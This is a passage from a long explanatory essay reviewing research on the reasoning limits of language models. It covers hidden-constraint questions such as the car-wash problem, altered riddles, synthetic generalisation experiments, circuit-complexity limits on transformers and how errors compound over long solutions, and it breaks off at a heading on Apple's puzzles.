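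Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much that requirement counts. They took seven open-weight models and calculated a score for each question:

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score means "walk" is more probable than "drive". At s = 2.4, for example, it is about 11 times as probable. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car.

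The score for the car wash fell as the distance grew, along a curve much like the one for the coffee shop. The requirement only moved the curve down by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. If the requirement had determined the answer, the score would have stayed below zero and hardly changed with distance.

At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.1 for the coffee shop and 2.4 for the car wash, so "walk" was more probable in both cases. For the car wash, "drive" did not become more probable until the distance reached a kilometre. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to give "drive" the higher probability at 100 metres. Its scores at 10 metres were already much lower, at 0.9 for the coffee shop and −2.1 for the car wash. According to Li and colleagues, it gave the right answer because its whole curve started low.

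Further tests support the researchers' suspicion about GPT-OSS-120B. In 16 other scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, it chose correctly only 48% of the time. The sloping curve alone may not be evidence of bad reasoning, because a long distance is another reason to drive, and a model's confidence might reasonably rise as reasons add up.

The curves also provide little evidence about reasoning models at their best, because the researchers read off the probabilities immediately after the question, before the model had written anything. A chain of thought might correct the answer the model initially favors.

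### The same question with and without the constraint

A model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be there, or because it tends to choose driving regardless. To distinguish these explanations, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, in one version and a lamp in the other. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the right choice for each version, which excluded most ambiguous questions.

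In July 2026 the researchers tested ten models with default reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but in 18% of trials it acted on one that the edit had removed. GPT-5.4 missed 8% of the requirements that applied and acted on 31% of those that didn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, missing 1% and acting on 12%. Human raters missed about 4% and acted on about 10%, but these figures understate human error because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.

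So the models also made the opposite mistake, and more often. This matters when repairing the fault, because a prompt that makes a model more cautious will raise its score on car-wash questions but lower it on the harmless counterparts. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models and scored both versions of the questions. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. Telling the models to think step by step changed almost nothing.

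The researchers' claim that "Frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem" is too sweeping. On the 16 scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time, while GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. The original question had been public for five months by then and may have entered some models' training data, though this evidently helped GPT-5.4 little.

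### Impossible plans full of numbers

In July 2026, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* by Wu, Xue and colleagues tested newer models on a related fault. It used 1,145 requests for help with plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car with petrol. Each request includes prices, distances or times that suggest a calculation. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and decline to do the calculation.

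Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%. MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest of the twelve scores, at 8.8%. Pass rates were lower on questions with more numbers.

The researchers kept only questions that had fooled a strong model and rewrote the ones that were too easy, so these results don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The four models they used for this filtering included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 also rewrote questions and graded answers, so its own score deserves particular caution.

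The pass mark was also strict, because an answer failed if it identified the problem early but then did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 passed only 27.1% of the questions, and another 44.0% of its answers failed in this way. Such an answer might state that an electric car has no petrol tank and then give the price of filling it, which is silly but still warns the user. Counting these answers, GLM-5.1 identified the problem early about 71% of the time.

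Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but that the form of the request suppresses it. Their evidence comes from answers in which four models had recognised the problem but complied anyway. When they asked the models about the impossible fact on its own, more than 90% of the new answers were correct. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the models had already shown this knowledge in their first answers. The experiment can't show whether a model also had the knowledge when it never mentioned the problem.

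In a second experiment, which covered all the questions, instructions to check first whether a plan is feasible substantially raised the pass rates of both models tested. This suggests that the knowledge was often available. But every question in this test contains an impossible plan, so a model that objected to everything would also score well. Li and colleagues' results show why such a prompt needs testing on ordinary requests too.

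### Misprints, ambiguity and time to think

A defender of the models could say that they assume a misprint. Someone who types a famous riddle with one word changed may have made a mistake, and answering the riddle they meant may be helpful. Rewording the trivial puzzles can't rule this out, because the reworded versions no longer resemble the famous riddles closely enough to suggest a misprint. Fascendini and colleagues' instructions also gave the models little room to question the wording.

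Models may fail on some altered riddles because they take the change for a misprint. But a considerate reader who suspected a misprint would normally mention it, and Malek and colleagues found that models sometimes copied the old solution without acknowledging any difference. A similar failure occurs with the car wash question, which is not a mistyped version of a better-known one. Adding a sentence to say that the wording is intentional would be an easy way to test the explanation.

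Fascendini and colleagues discuss the related defence that models reasonably expect a trick because nearly every text that looks like a riddle has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this particular question needed a trick. That reply is convincing from a user's point of view, but the defence suggests that the fault may come from the models' training data. If so, different training could change what they expect, and the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show that at least one model already behaves differently.

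Ambiguous questions also account for some errors. One altered riddle asks when Christmas ends, and the answer key gives 25 December. Someone who counts the twelve days of Christmas would choose a date in January. Lenient scoring removes only some of these cases. Li and colleagues guarded against ambiguity better by requiring agreement between raters, and models still made many errors on their pairs.

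It is harder to tell whether longer thinking fixes the fault. On the 149 variants in Phantom Recall, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. But other differences in the two models' training could explain the gain. Some reasoning models still did worse on the 64 trivial puzzles. o1's score fell by 27 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 13, while o3's held steady.

The direct test is to run one model on the same pairs with thinking switched on and off. Claude Opus 4.6 would be the obvious choice, since it answered nearly every original riddle correctly but only about a third of the altered ones. If thinking raised its score to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stored answer would be a bad first guess that the model can correct. If its score stayed near a third, the extra tokens would mostly be going into justifying the stored answer.

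## Tests with a known training set

Whether models fail altered riddles because they remember the originals depends on what they saw in training. Fascendini and colleagues' recitation test gives only limited evidence of what a model saw, because it may also have learned from thousands of near copies that it can't recite. Newly invented problems, such as the ARC puzzles, help, but they can still resemble something among the trillions of tokens in the training data.

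Even with a full list of the training texts, researchers would have to decide how different a problem must be to count as new. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a strict definition, under which a prompt is out of distribution if it has zero probability in the training distribution. This works for an artificial language in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". A prompt that begins with "ba" is out of distribution because no valid string begins that way. Web text has no such boundary, because almost any sequence of words has some tiny chance of appearing.

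Researchers can avoid both problems by training a model only on data they generate themselves. They then know exactly what the training set contains, but the model and its task are usually much simpler than those in commercial use.

### Copying even numbers

Long before transformers existed, Marcus trained a small network to copy strings of ten binary digits (*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, 1998). The network had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. When trained on all 1,024 possible strings, it copied them correctly. Marcus then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. Given a string of ten 1s, this network returned nine 1s and a final 0.

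Marcus informally gave people a five-digit version of the problem, and they consistently copied the final 1. He accepts that the network's answer fits the examples, which all ended in 0, but the network did not learn the rule that people infer.

The reason lies in how training adjusts a weight that leads to an output unit:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

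error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The last output unit's target is always 0. If the unit currently outputs 0.5, its error signal is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a hidden unit active at 0.8, the weight between them falls by 0.01. Each further example pushes the last output closer to 0. The other nine output units learn to copy, but the equation for the tenth doesn't include their targets or weights. The weights leading out of the last input unit never move from their random starting values, because its activation is 0 for every even number.

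The failure therefore depends on each digit having its own weights, which training adjusts independently. Adding hidden units or layers did not help. Marcus also trained a network to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, before training it to reverse the even ones, but it still could not reverse odd numbers.

A different design, in which a single unit copies the string one digit at a time, solves the problem easily because the same weight handles every position, including the last. Marcus agrees that this works, but he regards it as a symbolic program ("copy each digit in turn") built out of network parts.

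Transformers share weights in a similar way, because each layer applies the same weights at every position in the text. Attention also lets information at one position direct the model to another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the way a computer looks up an address in memory. Marcus's argument about separate digits therefore does not apply directly to positions in a transformer. It is stronger for tokens, because each token has its own list of numbers, and a model can't learn a useful list for a token that never appears in its training data.

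Marcus's experiment also shows how much "new" depends on how the input is encoded. He counts an input as inside the training space if each of its features has occurred in training, in any combination. If a model is trained on even numbers in binary, 7 falls outside the space because a 1 in the last place is a new feature. If a single unit's activation represented the whole number, 7 would lie between 6 and 8.

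### The "mirage" experiments

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to transformers that write out their intermediate steps. Each problem consists of a four-letter string and usually two operations. Rotation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A model asked to rotate APPL and then shift it should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer.

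There are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter strings. The researchers trained models from scratch on chosen combinations of operations, then changed the task, the length or the format. Their standard model had only four layers and about 68,000 weights. They repeated the experiments with models of up to 3 billion weights and also fine-tuned two existing language models on the same kind of data. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct outputs from the two fine-tuned models.

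| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same combination as in training | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One operation new | 0 | 0 |
| Both operations new | 0 | 0 |
| One step instead of two | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps instead of two | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32.30 | 9.96 |
| 30% noise in the prompt | 1.09 | 0.22 |

The new combinations matter most because the models had already practised each operation in them. One small model had learned only to rotate and then shift. When asked to rotate HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC as the first step, but then shifted the letters and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because rotating each letter 13 places through the alphabet twice restores the original.

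Models could also get the right answer after writing the wrong intermediate step. Rotating and then shifting gives the same result as shifting and then rotating, so a model trained on one order could correctly answer questions about the other. The researchers therefore added an operation that reverses the string, for which the order matters. A model trained to reverse and then shift solved none of the problems that required shifting first.

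When given new letters, a model trained on strings of the letters A to M made an error much like the one Marcus found. It had to shift NNNQ and then rotate it. Shifting reorders letters without changing them, so the model's intermediate steps in training had contained only A to M. For the shift, it wrote AACE instead of NNQN.

Models were just as rigid about length. One trained on four-letter strings got nothing exactly right with two, three, five or six letters, and it answered one five-letter problem with four letters. But every training string had four letters, so nothing in the data indicated that length could vary. When the researchers prepared the text in a way that exposed the model to a range of lengths, it did better.

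The format test is harder to interpret. The researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens at random. If a letter to be rotated is deleted or replaced, no solver has the information needed to rotate it. As expected, changes to less important parts of the prompt did less damage.

Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit on the error on new data:

test error ≤ training error + Λ × Δ + sampling error

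Here Δ measures the distance between the training and test distributions, and Λ is a constant that depends on the model and task. The formula allows the error to grow with distance but doesn't require it to. In the proof, Δ reaches 1 when the two distributions have no examples in common. The formula's limit on the error is then higher than the largest possible error, so it rules nothing out. The case against chain of thought therefore depends on the experiments.

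### Do tiny models speak for large ones?

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, larger models did better close to the training data but failed in the same way further from it, and the two fine-tuned language models followed the same pattern. These results address part of the objection that a model with 68,000 weights is weak evidence about one trained on much of the internet.

However, the fine-tuning may have created the rigid habit that the researchers then measured, because it ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about three million examples of a narrow exercise. Explaining rotation and shifting to Qwen3 in plain words and asking it to apply them, without fine-tuning, would be a better test of what it can already do.

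The training data also had little variety. With two or three operations, a model can learn each combination as a separate routine without learning a general way to chain operations. Commercial models have been trained on a huge number of procedures in different combinations, which should favour a general method more strongly. The experiments show that ordinary training on narrow data does not reliably produce such a method, but not what happens when the data contain hundreds of operations.

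After a model failed on a new combination, a small amount of further training on that combination quickly repaired its performance. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly expands the range of data familiar to the model. But a model that needs only a few examples has probably reused part of what it had already learned, since it has seen too few strings to memorise the rest. Further training had a much narrower effect on new strings. It helped when the training strings were close to the test strings, but no longer helped once they differed in three letters.

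### Keeping one rule after another is broken

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on the language of a's followed by equally many b's, which linguists write as aⁿbⁿ. A valid string obeys two rules, that the numbers of a's and b's match and that all the a's come first. They tested whether the model would add one more a to the prompt "bbaab". The prompt has already broken the rule about order, but another a would still make the numbers equal.

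The training loss does not reward the model for keeping the surviving rule on strings that never occur in training, because it weights each string by how often it occurs. Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this by giving two other models extra training, one with helpful examples and the other with misleading ones. All three models reached the same loss on ordinary test strings but kept the surviving rule at very different rates. The model without extra training kept it in 43.7% of cases. Its architecture and training method must have favoured that behaviour, since the data did not require it.

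*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to six languages and several architectures. These included the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, and Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer that works without attention. The table gives the percentage of completions that kept the surviving rule.

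| Surviving rule | Chance | Transformer | LSTM | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 15.4 | 65.7 | 37.6 | 29.6 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.3 | 18.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Square brackets paired and nested | 12.7 | 98.0 | 54.3 | 64.4 |
| Square brackets paired | 12.7 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 68.4 |
| Even number of a's, strings that should start with b | 50.0 | 44.5 | 86.2 | 59.1 |
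| Even number of a's, b's should come first | 50.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 | 95.9 |

In the first four languages, the transformer often kept a rule in situations that had zero probability in training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it can only reproduce whole patterns it has seen. In the last two, it did worse than chance, but it also did badly on ordinary prompts from those languages, so the failure was not specific to unfamiliar data. Transformers are known to have difficulty tracking whether a count is odd or even, a problem that falls under the formal limits on what they can compute.

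The figures are somewhat flattering, because Mészáros and colleagues report each model's highest accuracy and count only completions that the model ended by itself. They average over five training runs, and the transformer's results on aⁿbⁿ varied considerably between runs. As a rough guide to the difficulty, people in a small pilot study who had seen three examples did better than chance on aⁿbⁿ but worse than the transformer.

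Transformers kept a rule here but failed to combine two familiar operations in the mirage experiments. This may be because every training string in aⁿbⁿ requires the model to match the number of b's to the number of a's, so it constantly practises the skill it later has to reuse. In the mirage task, a model can succeed during training by attaching a fixed second step to the first. If so, generalisation depends on whether the training data require a model to learn the part separately from the whole.

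### Reversed facts, unusual rules and improbable answers

Marcus also argued that a network trained on the fact that Cain's sibling is Abel would not learn that Abel's sibling is Cain. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a similar fault in transformers, which they named the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that a fictitious person had composed a certain piece. The models could name the piece when given the composer, but when given the piece, they were no more likely to produce the composer's name than a random one. Larger models had the same fault.

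Next-token prediction explains much of this. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A but does not necessarily make A more likely after B. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the fault lay in how training stores facts in the weights.

The same year, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested models on what they called counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one convention changed. In base nine, for example, 25 + 38 is 64, because 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over. Addition takes the same steps in both bases, but base ten is vastly more common in text. GPT-4 solved some of the base-nine problems but was much less accurate than in base ten, which suggests that it mixes a partly general method with patterns learned from the usual case.

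Also in 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues linked accuracy to how probable a text is. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shift cipher more accurately when the hidden message was a likely sentence, although the decoding procedure was the same for unlikely ones. It also did better with a shift of 13, which is common online, than with rarer shifts.

These three findings predate reasoning models. When McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was probable text. GPT-5.4 also did well on Golikov and colleagues' scrambled competition problems, which are improbable text. These results don't show whether newer models can reverse facts stored in their weights.

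In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy, still listed interference from training statistics as a weakness of language models. They add that people have a related weakness. Both people and models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

### Mixtures of the familiar, or generalisation that widens

Zhao and colleagues take their results to mean that a model generalises only by blending patterns from its training data. In their view, more data would widen the range of problems it can handle, but it would still fail just outside that range. Griffiths and colleagues think models show real but incomplete generalisation, which improves with scale and better training. They agree that a new architecture trained on perfectly systematic data does not automatically generalise systematically. But they point to meta-learning,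 in which a model practises on many small tasks with different rules. This method has taught even small networks to recombine familiar parts in new ways.

Novel output alone doesn't show that a model does more than blend pieces of its training text. Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training set shared. Those sentences can't have been copied whole, but they could still have been assembled from familiar phrases.

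A better test would keep one combination of operations out of training while steadily increasing the number of other combinations in it. If models only blend nearby patterns, accuracy on the held-back combination should stay low as long as it remains equally far from the training examples. If variety teaches models a general way to combine operations, accuracy should rise. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with larger models don't test this, because they increased the number of weights without a comparable increase in the variety of tasks.

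A model's errors also help show how it solves a problem. A model that blends patterns should fall back on the nearest training example, as the model did when it shifted HUSP instead of rotating it again. Giving the original riddle's trick answer to an altered version looks like a similar error. A model that has learned a general but unreliable procedure should make more scattered mistakes, and more of them as the procedure gets longer.

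Researchers must fix the measure of distance from the training data before they run the test. Otherwise, defenders of the blending view can describe every success as close to the training data and every failure as far from it, so no result can count against their view. Zhao and colleagues propose a score that adds up new letters, new operations and new combinations, each with its own weight. With those weights fixed in advance, researchers could use the score to make predictions that could fail. Nobody can calculate it for a commercial model whose training data are secret, so the claim that such a model only blends what it has seen is still an extrapolation from much smaller experiments.

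## What a transformer can compute before it writes anything down

Proofs about the transformer architecture hold for every setting of the weights, so they apply even when the training data is secret. Most of them concern a single pass, in which the model reads the input and must give its answer as the next token.

Within a forward pass, information moves only up through the layers, so a result from layer 20 can affect later tokens only in layer 21 and above. A longer input adds parallel operations to each layer, but in an 80-layer model no chain of dependent operations can run through more than 80 layers.

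### Five cups and a thousand swaps

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 5. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 3 and 4. The ball stays at 5, moves to 3, stays there and then moves to 4. A simple program can follow any number of swaps by storing the ball's position and updating it after each swap, but each update depends on the previous one. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that more useful tasks, such as tracking the variables in a program or the characters in a long story, contain the same problem.

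A transformer has too few layers to apply a thousand swaps one after another, but it can combine swaps instead. Swapping 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 sends the cup at 1 to 5, the cup at 3 to 1 and the cup at 5 to 3, so one rearrangement can replace both swaps. If the model combines all the swaps in pairs at once, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it reduces 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that trained transformers learn a mechanism much like this.

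Each doubling of the number of swaps still requires another round. If each round took four layers, a 60-layer model could complete at most 15 rounds, enough for 32,768 swaps. Most experts believe that no method using a fixed number of layers could handle every number of swaps.

### Shallow circuits

Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth can solve, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The depth stays the same however long the input is, but the total number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length n, for example as n² or n³, but not as 2ⁿ.

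Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. Attention computes weighted averages, and threshold gates can add up a long list of numbers in a few levels. Each layer therefore corresponds to a few levels of gates, so a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth.

The proof assumes that the network stores numbers with limited precision, using a number of bits proportional to log₂ n for an input of n tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. With unlimited precision, a model could in principle pack its entire input into the digits of one number. The assumption is only a minor weakness, because Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

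Applying the theorem to the cups requires a second assumption, that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. NC¹ circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, as the pairing method does. Tracking five cups is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so a fixed-depth threshold circuit that solved it could be adapted to solve all the others. (With four cups, the rearrangements break down into stages that counting can handle, and threshold gates count well.) If the classes differ, as is widely believed, no transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. But nobody has proved that they differ, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that TC⁰ might even equal the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

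The theorem also doesn't give the number of swaps at which a particular model must fail. It concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, so a model could still be right on every sequence a user would type.

### Finding a grandmother in one layer

Another kind of proof doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Suppose a prompt lists n children with their mothers ("Anna's mother is Helen"), then lists the mothers of those women ("Helen's mother is Ruth"), and asks for the mother of Anna's mother. Answering requires composing two functions, by looking up Anna's mother in the first list and then looking up Helen's mother in the second. A single attention layer has to gather information from the second list before it has found the name Helen in the first.

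*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) turns this into a problem about three people. Grace has the first list, Faye has the second and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace tells him "Helen". Faye doesn't know which entry he will need, so she has to send her whole list. There are nⁿ possible lists, so this takes log₂(nⁿ) = n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell them apart when he needs an entry on which they differ.

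An attention layer is in Xavier's position. Each of its H heads compresses Faye's tokens into a list of d numbers, plus one number for their total weight, and each number has p bits. The layer therefore can't answer every such question correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

With 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision, the left side of the inequality is 198,144 bits. The limit then applies once each list has more than about 14,400 entries. For randomly filled lists twice that long, Peng and colleagues' formula gives an error rate of at least 18%.

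A second layer removes this obstacle, because the first layer can find Helen's name and the second can look up her mother. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a bound for L layers that have to compose L functions, again without relying on an unproven conjecture. It applies when Hdp ≤ n^(1/16ᴸ). For the bound to apply to two layers of the size above, the input would need about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens. The proof is an advance in theory, but real inputs are far too short for it to explain any real model's mistakes.

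### What written steps add

Tracking the ball under the cups becomes easy if the model can write down its position after each swap. Each pass then needs only the last written position and the next swap to work out the new position. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that writing sends a result from the deepest layer back to the shallowest. This gets around the one-way flow of information within a pass.

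In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much writing intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute on an input of n tokens.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including tracking the cups |
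| Polynomial in n | Exactly what an ordinary algorithm can in polynomial time |

For the last two rows, they showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time as it moves along a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, attention adds up all the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was there and retrieves what it wrote. The construction requires an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report a 2026 proof that transformers with standard softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if they can write an unlimited number of steps.

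A polynomial number of steps can still be large. An algorithm that takes n² steps would need 100 million written tokens for an input of 10,000 tokens. Designs that run the same layers repeatedly can add sequential steps without writing them out, as *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes.

Experiments show that writing out intermediate steps helps. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than picking one of the five at random. In an earlier test in *Statler* (2023), GPT-3 tracked a ball under one of three cups as the cups were swapped. It did best when it stated the ball's position right after each swap. It did less well when it read all the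 swaps first and then listed the positions, and the gap widened as the number of swaps grew. Tracking three cups is within TC⁰, so writing can help even where no known theorem shows that it is necessary.

### What training finds

A proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem doesn't show that training will find that setting. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learned simple tracking tasks fairly efficiently when every example had the same length. Learning several lengths at once took far more data, even though the tests used only lengths from the training range. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers learned to follow variables that swap values in Python code only when the training data frequently showed the variables' values along the way, which ordinary code seldom does.

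*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a transformer on problems that require following a chain of links to its end, rewarding only the final answer. The model learned to write out the links one at a time. In one experiment, the training problems needed at most four steps, yet the model solved every test problem, including those that needed up to eleven. The paper's proof that training produces this method depends on having enough short problems in the training data. Without them, a model that starts out guessing rarely reaches a right answer to learn from.

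### What carries over to longer inputs

A method learned in training may still fail on inputs longer than those in the training data. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connect this to a small programming language called C-RASP. Its programs can count the earlier tokens that meet some condition, and add, subtract and compare these counts. They can refer to a token's position only in restricted ways. If a C-RASP program solves a task, the theory predicts that a transformer trained on short examples will also handle longer ones.

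One such task is deciding whether a string contains more a's than b's. The program counts the a's and b's and compares the totals, which works equally well for ten letters or ten thousand.

Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can decide whether the number of b's is even for strings of every length. Attention naturally produces proportions, so a model can detect a majority of b's by comparing their proportion with one half. For parity, it would have to distinguish 500 b's in a thousand letters from 501 and change its answer with every additional b. Yet parity is well inside TC⁰, and there are transformers that compute it reliably. The trouble with odd and even counts in Mészáros and colleagues' experiments therefore reflects the solutions that training produces, not the limits of TC⁰.

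To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Of the 17 simple artificial languages they used, 13 have a C-RASP program, and the models succeeded on the longer inputs for all 13. They failed on the other four, one of which requires only remembering whether the last letter other than e was a b. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division for models trained on lengths up to 200 and tested on lengths up to 500.

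The theory predicts these experiments well, but its guarantee applies to an idealised learner, which fits all the shorter inputs perfectly and then picks nearly the simplest transformer that does so. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) still relies on this kind of learner. The guarantee also doesn't give the training length at which it begins to hold, and according to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no general procedure can compute one. Oddly, the theory predicts eventual success on parity with at most a million b's, because a C-RASP program could list every even number up to a million and compare the number of b's with each, though ordinary training would probably never find that program.

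Commercial models show a similar but not identical pattern. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests four kinds of variables: those that stay constant, those that receive new values, those that change by a calculation such as x = x + 5, and those that swap values. Several Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two kinds. On the other two, their scores fell sharply as the sequences grew longer and were near zero on the hardest problems.

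A model can find the value of a constant or an overwritten variable by searching the text for its latest assignment. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* gives this ability to reread the whole input as a main reason transformers do so well despite their limits. Searching doesn't work for x = x + 5, because the value depends on all the earlier changes. But if the values stay within a fixed range, wrapping round like the hours on a clock, tracking them is still inside TC⁰. The decline on such updates is therefore a failure to learn something the architecture could do.

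### What the theorems imply for "dead end"

The theorem supports the claim that the transformer must be changed. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no amount of data or training will let a transformer of fixed depth track five cups through an unlimited number of swaps in a single pass. But as Merrill and Sabharwal state in their 2022 paper, the theorem doesn't cover a model that conditions on its own output, which a reasoning model does with every token it writes. A model that can run programs needs to write only a loop of a few lines to follow a million swaps. Both methods keep the transformer and add to it, although the extra steps take time and a long written solution leaves more room for mistakes.

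Replacing the transformer wouldn't automatically remove the limit either. Transformers train efficiently because they process all the tokens of a text in parallel, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. Merrill and colleagues later proved that Mamba and several related designs are also confined to TC⁰.

The theorems don't explain the errors on elementary riddles. GPT-4's success on the Alice riddle varied widely with the number of sisters, though that number doesn't change how many steps the answer takes. Models also did worse on famous puzzles that had been made trivial than on the originals, though the trivial versions needed less computation. Peng and colleagues suggest their bound as a possible cause of hallucinations, and their opening example is a model that got the birthday of Chopin's father wrong when both necessary facts were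 in the prompt. But the bound only begins to apply at thousands of entries, so it can't explain a failure with two.

Once written steps are allowed, arguments about what is computable also no longer distinguish language models from their proposed replacements. Marcus's hybrids and LeCun's world models would run on ordinary computers, so for any problem they could solve in polynomial time, some transformer could solve it with polynomially many written steps. If those designs are better, it will be because they learn the right procedures from less data, carry them out more reliably or need less computation.

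## How errors build up over long solutions

Writing out steps lets a transformer get past the limits of a single pass, but it can make a mistake at every step. LeCun used this to argue against language models at a New York University debate in March 2023. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.

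If a model makes an error with probability e at each step, the chance that it gets through n steps without one is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time (e = 0.01), the probability that the whole solution is correct would be 0.37 at 100 steps and about 0.00004 at 1,000.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every error as final. If the model instead catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.0001 per step, and the chance of a correct solution at 1,000 steps rises to about 0.90. The chance still falls as solutions get longer, reaching 0.37 at 10,000 steps, but a solution can be a hundred times as long as it could without correction before the chance drops to that level.

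The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. If a model misreads the rules in one run out of a hundred, gets every step of that run wrong and makes no mistakes otherwise, its average error rate is still 1% per step, but 99% of its 1,000-step solutions are perfect. Dependence between errors can also make results worse, if one mistake makes the next more likely.

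Even with both assumptions in place, the same arithmetic can support optimism. Sinha and colleagues solve it for the number of steps H that a model with accuracy p completes with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance on a task of 693 steps, and with 99.99%, on one of about 6,900. Each improvement is less than one percentage point and would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Progress on long tasks, which METR tracks by measuring time horizons, can therefore be rapid while scores on short tasks level off.

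The formula applies equally to a language model, a person copying out a thousand numbers, and a robot carrying out a thousand-step plan. People finish such tasks because they check their work, so the real dispute is whether language models can do the same.

### Apple's four puzzles

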